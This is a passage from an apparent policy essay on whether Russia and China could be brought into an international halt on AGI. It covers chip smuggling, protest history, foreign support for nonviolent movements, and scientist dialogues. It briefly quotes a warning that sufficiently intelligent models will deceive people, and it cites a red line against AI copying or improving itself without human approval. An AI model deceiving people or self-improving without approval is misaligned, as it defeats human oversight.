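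Sber runs on stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and some Russian hardware. In May 2026 Gref said he hoped to use Chinese processors for GigaChat. The most likely supplier is Huawei, but Sber would have to compete with customers as large as ByteDance, which alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's newest chip.

The rest arrives through middlemen. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion, from over 300 suppliers in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China (UNN's *Russian companies purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia components* summarises the investigation). Most suppliers made a single delivery, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія в обхід санкцій закупила чипів Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро*. The United States or the European Union later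 sanctioned nearly 80 of them, but sanctions have little effect on a supplier that intended to make only one sale.

At the 2025 price of an H100, €100 million would buy about 3,600 chips. These could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under three months, but would need more than two years for 10²⁶. The real number of chips is probably lower, because some of the goods were small components that Ukrainian intelligence has since found in drones and a missile, although customs records also miss whatever smugglers did not declare. Either way, the trade is small compared with the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the one alleged scheme to supply China.

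Russia is also short of money and staff. Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor, told The New York Times that a serious competitor to the best models would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars, which Russian business doesn't have, according to УНІАН's *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*. Many technology workers have left since the invasion, as Mint's *Russia’s AI ambitions marred by Ukraine war, labour shortage, western sanctions* notes.

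### What a halt would do to Russia

If the United States halted alone, the effect on Russia would be small at first. Russia already gets no American chips legally, and most of the foreign models it uses are Chinese. Russian developers would remain six to eight months behind China. If China needed five to ten months to catch up with the halted American developers, Russia might need 11 to 18. Russia would take longer if Beijing restricted exports of its best models, as it is reportedly considering.

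If China stopped as well, Russia would have nobody to follow. The table uses Gan's equation to estimate roughly how many months Russia would then need to reach the level at which the United States had stopped. Nobody has published a reliable count of Russia's AI chips, so the estimates assume that it has 1 per cent as many as the leading American programme and uses them all for research.

| Where Russia starts | No new chips | Chip stock doubles every six months |
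|---|---|---|
| Its own models, 12 months behind | 87 | 31 |
| The last Chinese open weights, 6 months behind | 51 | 24 |

Reaching the top of Gan's index would take more than 30 years without new chips, but only about four and a half years if the stock of chips doubled every six months. The starting point hardly affects that result. The 1 per cent is a guess, and a country that buys through middlemen would find it very hard to double its stock that fast, so the true time is probably well over four and a half years. Still, an agreement to stop AGI could leave Russia out for decades only if it also cut off the country's chip supply.

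Chinese intermediaries have shipped Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to Russia through shell companies, according to an investigation that RBC-Ukraine cites. If China joined a halt and enforced it, Russia would lose a source of both chips and models.

Washington couldn't do nearly as much by itself. American trade in goods with Russia fell from about $36 billion in 2021 to $3.5 billion in 2024, by US government figures, so there is little left to cut. Washington could still punish more of the banks and traders in third countries that help Russia buy chips, but most of the pressure would fall on China, Turkey and the Gulf states, whose help a treaty would need. Lifting sanctions would be a stronger inducement, but the sanctions exist because of the war, and America's European allies would object to lifting them in return for a promise about AI.

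### Refusing, hosting and sabotage

Russia could do more damage to an agreement by staying out than by racing. Its smuggled chips would leave it far behind the frontier, but they could still reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a week. The draft's last resort is force, which would be extremely dangerous to use against a country with nuclear weapons. Russia also has a veto in the UN Security Council, which matters because Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

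A country outside the agreement could also take in developers trying to escape it. Russia would be an unattractive refuge for an American laboratory because it has few chips, it is at war, and its security services check what chatbots say about politics. It could more plausibly host hidden Chinese chips, since the two countries share a long border and smuggling routes already exist. This is speculation, and no evidence of such a plan has come to light.

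The third possibility is sabotage, which some strategists already count on to deter a race. Russia could try it against others, but so far the attacks have been on its own data centres. In autumn 2026 Ukrainian drones damaged three Yandex data centres and hit another that Sber was building, according to Главком's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*. Two days before his speech, Putin approved a programme to build data centres far from the front, in the Kuzbass coalfield and Yakutia, possibly inside worked-out mines. The attacks made computing more expensive, but Sber still presented a new version of GigaChat at the conference.

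### What Moscow says about limits

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Putin's investment envoy, Kirill Dmitriev, dismissed the idea. He wrote that the genie could not go back into the bottle, according to RT's *Дмитриев назвал невозможным замедление развития ИИ* (2026).

Russian diplomats mostly object to other countries making the rules. In July, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov compared some states' technology policies to the East India companies and rejected sanctions that deny developing countries the data and computing power to build their own models (РИА Новости's *В МИД высказались о попытках помешать странам развиваться в области ИИ* (2026)). Both draft treaties rely on control of chips to bring other countries in, a method Moscow has already objected to.

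At the Security Council in September, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, accepted that AI carries risks and that human control should reduce them. But he said that each state should decide what form that control takes and that any international dialogue must proceed by consensus, as РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports. Consensus would give Russia a veto over any outcome.

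Russia is firmest in opposing limits on military AI. Its ambassador to the UN, Vasily Nebenzia, said in October that he saw no convincing grounds for further restrictions or bans, according to mosregtoday.ru's *Небензя*. The United States joined Russia in voting against informal talks on military AI, which the General Assembly approved by 167 to 5, according to the United Nations record. The American delegation feared a step towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

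In November, a UN committee adopted Russia's resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution calls for wider access to the technology, warns against a few companies and states monopolising it, and does not cover military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

None of these statements proposes a limit on how capable AI may become. Moscow, in third place, seems to expect that any freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage. In his November speech, Putin did call for a list of actions that AI agents may not take without human supervision. He also opposed excessive restrictions and said that Russia must set its own requirements for the safety and behaviour of its models, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). Allowing foreign inspectors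 into Russian data centres would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Russia tends to follow China on AI governance. Putin and Xi endorsed the proposal for Beijing's new AI organisation in a joint declaration in May, and Russia signed up to it in July. If Beijing ever wanted a halt, it would have far more influence in Moscow than Washington or any protest group has.

### The anti-war protests of 2022

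On 24 February 2022, within hours of the invasion, Russians protested in dozens of cities. OVD-Info, a Russian group that records arrests and finds lawyers for protesters, counted more than 1,900 detentions that day and more than 5,000 on 6 March. The protests revived in September when Putin called up reservists, and the police detained over 2,400 people in about a week. The total had passed 19,000 by the end of the year and grew by only a few hundred in 2023.

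Nobody has a reliable count of how many people took part, but the number was certainly far below the five million that the 3.5 per cent rule would require. The protests didn't stop the war or the call-up.

On 4 March, eight days after the invasion, parliament passed and Putin signed amendments that made spreading "false information" about the armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. "Discrediting" the armed forces brought a fine for a first offence and could bring prison for a second. In practice, people could get into trouble just for calling the invasion a war.

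Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow district councillor, was the first person to receive a prison term under the new law on false information. A court gave him seven years in July 2022 because he had objected at a council meeting to holding a children's drawing contest while children were dying in Ukraine. The artist Sasha Skochilenko also got seven years, for replacing five supermarket price tags with messages about the war. Vladimir Kara-Murza, an opposition politician, got 25 years for treason and other charges after he criticised the war in speeches abroad. An exchange with Western countries freed Skochilenko and Kara-Murza in August 2024, but Gorinov remained in prison, and a court added three years to his sentence that November.

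None of the three had led a crowd. In terms of Kuran's thresholds, these sentences punish the people who would go first.

Many Russians who opposed the war left the country, and their departure may have done more to slow Russian AI than any protest. A campaign against AGI needs the people who can build it to refuse, and emigration is the safest way for a Russian engineer to refuse because it doesn't require coordinating with others or facing a judge. But most emigrants left because of the war, the call-up or the economy, and some will have taken their skills to AI companies elsewhere.

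### How Shies stopped a landfill

Less than two years before the invasion, Russians won a long fight against a project that Moscow wanted. The fight began in the summer of 2018, when people from the settlement of Urdoma, in the northern region of Arkhangelsk, found builders clearing forest near the disused Shies railway station. Nobody had asked the residents about the plan, which was to bring in 500,000 tonnes of rubbish a year for 20 years from Moscow, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

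They set up a camp beside the site and kept it going through two winters. Volunteers took shifts to watch the builders and obstruct deliveries, and private guards fought with them several times. In December 2018 organisers claimed that 30,000 people had attended rallies across the region, which would be nearly 3 per cent of its population. An August 2019 survey by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, found that 95 per cent of the region's residents opposed the landfill.

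Putin said in May 2019 that officials must take account of local opinion, and construction stopped soon afterwards. The regional governor, who had called the protesters riff-raff, resigned in April 2020. His replacement opposed the project, and the region cancelled it in June.

The campaigners against the landfill had several advantages that opponents of AGI would lack. The harm was easy to picture, and it united pensioners, communists, liberals and people who had never protested before. The site was so remote that a small camp could interfere with supplies. Moscow could also concede easily by sending its rubbish elsewhere and blaming the governor, when the Kremlin wanted a good result in a national vote on constitutional changes. Putin had no personal stake in the landfill, but he has publicly linked AI to Russia's independence and its shortage of workers.

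A campaign like Shies might stop one data centre. As with the chemical plant in Xiamen, the government could then build it somewhere else.

### Protest that remains possible

Local protests continued under the wartime laws, at least for a while. In June 2025 several thousand people attended a permitted rally in the Siberian republic of Altai against a plan to abolish village councils. Some protesters later blocked a main road, and the police made arrests. The authorities passed the reform anyway.

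A successful campaign also gives its leaders little protection later. In 2020 the activist Fail Alsynov helped lead a campaign in Bashkortostan, a republic near the Urals, that saved a hill called Kushtau from mining. In January 2024 a court sentenced him to four years for inciting hatred in a speech at another environmental protest. Thousands gathered outside the courthouse, and courts have since imprisoned dozens of them.

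Internet shutdowns affect far more people than a mine or a landfill. Since May 2025 the authorities have repeatedly cut off mobile internet across whole regions, usually citing Ukrainian drones. In April 2018, when the government tried to block the messaging service Telegram, more than 12,000 people attended a legal rally in Moscow. Officials have since made permits much harder to get, in some cases by citing Covid rules years after the pandemic. Evidence about street protest in 2026 is limited, partly because the government has blocked OVD-Info's website and driven most independent journalists abroad, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that people have accepted the shutdowns.

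There is no known Russian campaign against AGI or a data centre. The drone attacks could give people an unusually strong reason to object to a new data centre, because building one nearby might make their town a target. But saying so in public would be risky, since it would touch on the war.

Evidence of what Russians think about AI is just as limited. Pravda.ru mentions a survey in which 80 per cent said AI should assist people in important areas such as medicine and finance rather than make decisions for them. Another 13 per cent would trust it with simple tasks. The article doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size, and Russians have good reason to be careful about what they tell pollsters. The question didn't mention AGI or a halt. Someone who wants a doctor to make the final decision could easily agree with Putin, who wants much more AI under human supervision.

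## What outsiders can do for movements under authoritarian rule

Stop AI promises to do everything in its power to help people in China and Russia resist, but doesn't say how. Help could mean money, training, publicity, or a place to live for people who have to flee. Other campaigners have been more cautious. ControlAI lobbies legislators for limits on superintelligence, and its *How to Help* says the group does no direct advocacy in China but will put volunteers in touch with organisations that focus on the country.

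### Which kinds of help went with success

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2021), which covers the 67 non-violent maximalist campaigns active between 2000 and 2013, plus the South African movement against apartheid. Chenoweth and Stephan recorded who gave what to whom, and when, for 25,265 publicly reported acts of outside support. They also interviewed more than 80 people about eight of the campaigns.

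Activists received less than 4 per cent of this support, while two thirds went to governments, often as official aid for civil society or democratic institutions. About 82 per cent of the acts were financial. Training accounted for only 109 acts, or 0.4 per cent, but it was the type of support most consistently linked with good results.

| Support | When | What it went with |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In the five years before the campaign | More participants and defections, fewer deaths, less violence by protesters |
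| Training | At the campaign's peak | More participants, more success |
| Help for local media | At the peak | More defections, fewer deaths, more success |
| Help for legal opposition parties | At the peak | More participants, more success |
| Help from international non-governmental organisations | At the peak | More success |
| Help from foreign governments | At the peak | Fewer deaths, less violence by protesters, no direct link with success |
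| Money given directly to the movement | Overall | Fewer participants |
| Backing from individuals, such as celebrities | At the peak | More deaths |
| Help for armed groups in the country | At the peak | No non-violent campaign succeeded |

Diplomatic pressure is harder to judge from the numbers. Interviewees valued it, and a Sudanese activist said that foreign diplomats at a political prisoner's trial had sent the government a clear message. When a government's foreign ally withdrew its support, more people protested but more of them died. Sanctions could encourage protesters, but in Sudan and Syria they also required American donors to get special licences before helping. Refuge kept activists alive, though one donor suspected that money had gone to Sudanese exiles because they were easier to reach, and that this had hurt the movement.

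These are correlations, and trainers may simply choose movements that already look promising. The results for training before a campaign are more persuasive, because nobody could be sure then that a campaign would happen. But 109 acts of training is a very small sample, and Chenoweth and Stephan ran several hundred statistical models, so some patterns could be due to chance, although they report those that held up across many models. They also count a letter of sympathy and a multimillion-dollar grant as one act each, and warn that their findings may not apply to campaigns with smaller goals than changing a government, which would include a campaign against AGI, at least in its stated goals.

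### Serbia, 2000

Serbia is the favourite example of advocates of outside help. President Slobodan Milošević had just faced a NATO bombing campaign, and an international tribunal had charged him with war crimes, which unsettled some of his senior commanders. A youth movement called Otpor was already organising against him. It funded itself at first and had built a considerable organisation before any foreign money arrived.

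The help was generous when it came. The US Congress set aside $50 million for civil society and the opposition. Donors mostly gave Otpor equipment, office space and advertising instead of salaries, and it had only one paid staff member. In the spring of 2000 an American consultant, Robert Helvey, taught a seminar on non-violent conflict to Otpor members in Budapest. "It helped us understand what we were already doing," said Ivan Marovic, one of Otpor's founders. Foreign broadcasters reached Serbs through a ring of transmitters in neighbouring territories, and Western donors helped a Serbian group train thousands of election monitors.

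Milošević tried to steal the election that autumn, and weeks of strikes, roadblocks and mass protests followed. American officials told military commanders directly that they would face prosecution and travel bans if they shot at protesters. Then Russia, Milošević's main patron, withdrew its support. Its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, assured him that he would not be charged with war crimes if he resigned, a promise Ivanov had no authority to make. Milošević stepped down immediately after the meeting.

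Ray Jennings, who worked on the American aid programme, thinks Milošević would probably have fallen without much outside help, though perhaps later and differently. Daniel Serwer, a Balkans specialist, told Chenoweth and Stephan that the Serbs had controlled the process throughout, which gave them credibility at home.

### Belarus, 2020

Otpor's veterans later trained activists in Belarus, which President Alexander Lukashenko had ruled since 1994, but the results were poor. Foreign donors paid some members of the youth movement Zubr, which caused jealousy and accusations of corruption, and many people believed Russian intelligence had infiltrated the group. In March 2006, protests against a fraudulent election hardly spread beyond the capital, Minsk, and the police broke them up.

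The next big attempt was far stronger, and foreigners contributed much less to it. In August 2020 Lukashenko claimed 80 per cent of the vote, and the police beat and tortured people who objected. Crowds in Minsk then reached perhaps 200,000, about 2 per cent of the country's population. Workers at state factories went on strike, some police officers resigned, and staff walked out of state television.

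Russia helped Lukashenko through the worst weeks. Russian journalists replaced the strikers at state television. President Putin said he had formed a police reserve that could go to Belarus if the situation got out of control, and in September he promised a loan of $1.5 billion. The European Union and the United States imposed sanctions, Poland and Lithuania took in exiles, and Belarusians abroad raised money for people who had lost their jobs. These sanctions and aid did not split the security services, which detained more than 30,000 people.

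Putin never sent the reserve, so it's hard to say how much Russia's backing mattered. Lukashenko's security chiefs were loyal before Moscow offered anything, and he might have stayed in power without it. But Belarusian officers who were considering changing sides had good reason to think their government would last, whereas Serbian officers had good reason to think theirs would not.

Mikita Mikado, the Belarusian co-founder of the software company PandaDoc, was living in California when he publicly offered financial help to police officers who wanted to resign. Civil resistance depends on this kind of defection. The authorities could not reach Mikado, but within weeks they raided PandaDoc's Minsk office and arrested four employees, one of whom spent almost a year in custody.

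China has no patron that could abandon it as Russia abandoned Milošević. Russia relies on Chinese trade, but Beijing is unlikely to use that leverage to help protesters. Western governments may not help much either. Shay's *Into the Fray* finds that democracies are less likely to support a campaign abroad when they depend economically on the government it opposes. That would make Washington more reluctant to back a movement in China than one in Russia, with which it now trades little.

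### When help looks like interference

Governments routinely call protesters foreign agents, and the accusation damages protesters' reputation even among people who sympathise with their cause. *Muddying the Waters* (Chow and Levin, 2025) reports survey experiments in which Americans and Canadians read about an imaginary protest against an oil pipeline. Some also read that intelligence agencies believed a foreign country had helped the protesters. In this group, the share who strongly agreed that the police should arrest the protesters was about 7 percentage points higher in the United States and 8 in Canada. Alleged foreign training damaged the protesters' reputation as much as alleged funding. This complicates Chenoweth and Stephan's advice, since training is the help they recommend most.

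People in China or Russia might react differently. They may be used to such accusations and ignore them, or they may find them more believable because the United States really is trying to hold their country back. Asadzadehmamaghani's survey experiment among Iranian intellectuals suggests that foreign support does the most harm when protesters have asked for it, because the government's claim of collusion then sounds true.

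A campaign against AGI would be especially easy to discredit in China. A group from San Francisco urging Chinese people to shut down their AI industry would look like an extension of the American chip controls. The campaign would be harder to discredit if American companies had already stopped developing AGI, as Stop AI intends, and Chinese people believed they had.

### What the law does to local partners

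China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations took effect in January 2017. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was its main drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*, and also oversees the groups' registration. The law forbids them to engage in or fund political activities, as translated in Hogan Lovells' *Law of the PRC on Administration of Foreign NGOs Activities within China*. Unless a group registers an office or files each temporary activity with the authorities, it may not work in China or pay or authorise anyone there to act for it, according to China Justice Observer.

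Stop AI could not realistically register. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) describes broad informal bans on advocacy and labour work, and officials have wide discretion to refuse. Staying outside the country may not avoid the law either, since ICNL (2025) lists the law's application to activities abroad as a recent development.

The law also punishes Chinese people who knowingly work with an unregistered group or take its money. In serious cases, they can be detained for up to ten days. But prosecutors can bring much harsher charges. In June 2024 a court in Guangzhou sentenced the journalist Huang Xueqin to five years in prison and the labour activist Wang Jianbing to three and a half for inciting subversion. The case against them included gatherings at Wang's home and online classes on non-violent movements. Chinese criminal law also calls for heavier sentences when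 someone commits subversion with a foreign organisation.

Russia has two sets of rules. Since 2012 the government has labelled organisations, and later individuals, "foreign agents". At first the label applied only to those who had received foreign money, but since 2022 officials have only had to decide that someone is under foreign influence. Those labelled must say so on everything they publish, and repeated failures to do this can lead to prison.

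The other label, "undesirable organisation", is worse. Since 2015, prosecutors have been able to use it to ban a foreign group without going to court. Anyone who takes part in a banned group's work faces a fine for the first offence and up to four years in prison for the second, while anyone who organises its work can get six years for a first offence. In May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Grigory Melkonyants, who led Russia's best-known election monitors, to five years in prison for allegedly working with a European network of election-monitoring groups. American organisations had brought that network's observers to Ukraine in 2004, where they helped expose a stolen election.

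Even a small payment can be dangerous. Ksenia Karelina, a Russian-American living in Los Angeles, gave about $50 to an American charity that helps Ukraine. When she visited her family in Russia, she was arrested and sentenced to 12 years for treason. She returned to the US in a prisoner exchange in April 2025. A Russian without an American passport would have had much less chance of being exchanged.

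Stop AI says "we should be prepared to die", but it is unclear who "we" includes. Wynd Kaufmyn served seven days for blocking OpenAI's door. A Chinese engineer who took an online class from the same group could face years in prison, and the police might question the engineer's family and colleagues. Stop AI's members can accept risks only for themselves. At the very least, local people would have to make the first approach, know the risks of contact, and choose what to ask for. A foreign group should also assume that the police will read its messages and that a volunteer might be an informer.

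### The American cuts

In Serbia and Ukraine, the US government paid for much of the training, broadcasting and election monitoring. It has since dismantled a large part of the system that funded this work. President Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the US Agency for International Development closed that July, leaving its remaining programmes to the State Department. The National Endowment for Democracy, which funds groups abroad, had to sue for money that Congress had already approved. Its partner institutes, which had worked with the Serbian opposition, laid off most of their staff.

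In March 2025 Trump also ordered the agency that oversees US broadcasting abroad to shrink to the minimum the law allows. Voice of America put nearly all its staff on leave, and Radio Free Asia, which had reported on the Lianyungang protests, stopped producing news that October.

Some of this remains. Congress kept money for the endowment in the 2026 budget, Radio Free Asia resumed some broadcasts to China early that year, and Voice of America was covering talks between the American and Chinese leaders in November. But trainers have found other work and local partners have closed, and restoring funding doesn't quickly bring them back.

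The cuts also affected research into what works. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) had been testing its training for activists in Tunisia, Nicaragua and Sudan with randomised trials, the best way to separate the effect of training from how promising the trainees already were. In an evidence review, the institute called foreign support for non-violent movements often haphazard. In March 2025 the administration took over the institute and dismissed most of its staff.

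A campaign against AGI might not want American government money anyway, since it would confirm what Beijing and Moscow say about such campaigns. The loss of independent news and of tools for getting around censorship is more serious, because people could use both without any contact with a foreign campaign.

### Scientists who can talk to both governments

Outside experts can also reach an authoritarian government through its scientists. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and the meetings became a regular series. The Soviet participants came with their government's approval and couldn't speak freely, but they reported what they learned back to Moscow.

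At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect secret nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The scientists had given the two governments a method they could use, but the governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

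The closest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023 and brings together leading Western and Chinese scientists. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line is much less than a halt, but it would forbid the most dangerous form of recursive self-improvement.

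Andrew Yao, one of the organisers, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. According to MIRI, he warned in 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone further, telling the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction and signing that year's open letter calling for a pause. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, said at the same event that existing agreements on AI were too fragmented.

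None of the three seems to have suffered for supporting a pause. All hold leading positions in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in February 2025 as their country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. So a Chinese scientist can evidently support a pause in public and still represent China abroad, at least if they speak at conferences rather than to crowds.

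How much they influence policy is less clear. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, point out that academics are often a main channel for policy ideas in China, and that a speech by Xi Jinping suggested the group might be affecting the leadership's thinking. But the association mainly represents China in international discussions and doesn't appear to test models itself. Singer and his co-authors think Beijing backed it largely to gain a place in those discussions, while the government's immediate priority remained economic growth.

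They proposed watching whether top leaders took up the subject and whether concrete commitments followed. Xi has since warned publicly about losing control of AI, so the concern has reached the top leadership, whether or not the scientists were the reason. But his government rejected a slowdown in September 2026. The scientists may have influenced what Chinese leaders worry about without changing how fast they want to develop AI.

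After a serious accident, leaders would want advice from experts they already trusted, as Gorbachev trusted Velikhov, so those experts could matter a great deal. A protest group can help them by pressing its own government to negotiate and by paying for meetings and translation. But it could harm them by publicly claiming them as allies in resisting the Chinese government.

### What a movement against AGI would need

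Any movement would need a demand that people could understand and officials could grant. Stop AI's proposal would be a very bad starting point in China or Russia. Besides banning AGI, it would ban all AI-generated text and images, end the use of AI in surveillance and censorship, and protect free speech and the right to assemble. Many people would agree with parts of it, but either government would treat it as the programme of a political opposition. A ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human approval would be much narrower, and Chinese scientists have already endorsed it.

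Local people would also need to lead the demand, preferably people with reputations the authorities would hesitate to attack, like the poet Olzhas Suleimenov in Kazakhstan. Foreigners can't supply these leaders. The democracy specialist Thomas Carothers, whom Chenoweth and Stephan quote, wrote that outside support can boost civic groups but can't create them where none exist.

Leaders need a safe way to talk, and that is getting harder to find. Bitchat, an encrypted messaging app that works offline, has disappeared from China's App Store, according to the Human Rights Foundation. Well-meant technology can also make things worse. Foreign developers released a privacy tool called Haystack to Iranian dissidents before it was ready, and its faults exposed some activists. A foreign group with no security experts should not hand out software.

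Allies inside the laboratories would need practical help. An engineer who refuses to work on AGI needs another job, and one who reveals a secret project needs somewhere safe to live. Foreign governments could offer both of them visas and protection without organising anything inside China or Russia. This might be the most useful thing American campaigners could request from Washington, although the offer would have to cover the engineers' families too.

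This preparation takes years. The training associated with larger and less violent campaigns took place in the five years before they began. China could catch up within a year of an American halt, so the preparation would have to begin well before the halt, while American companies were still racing to build AGI. Chinese citizens could then reasonably ask why the Americans didn't stop first.
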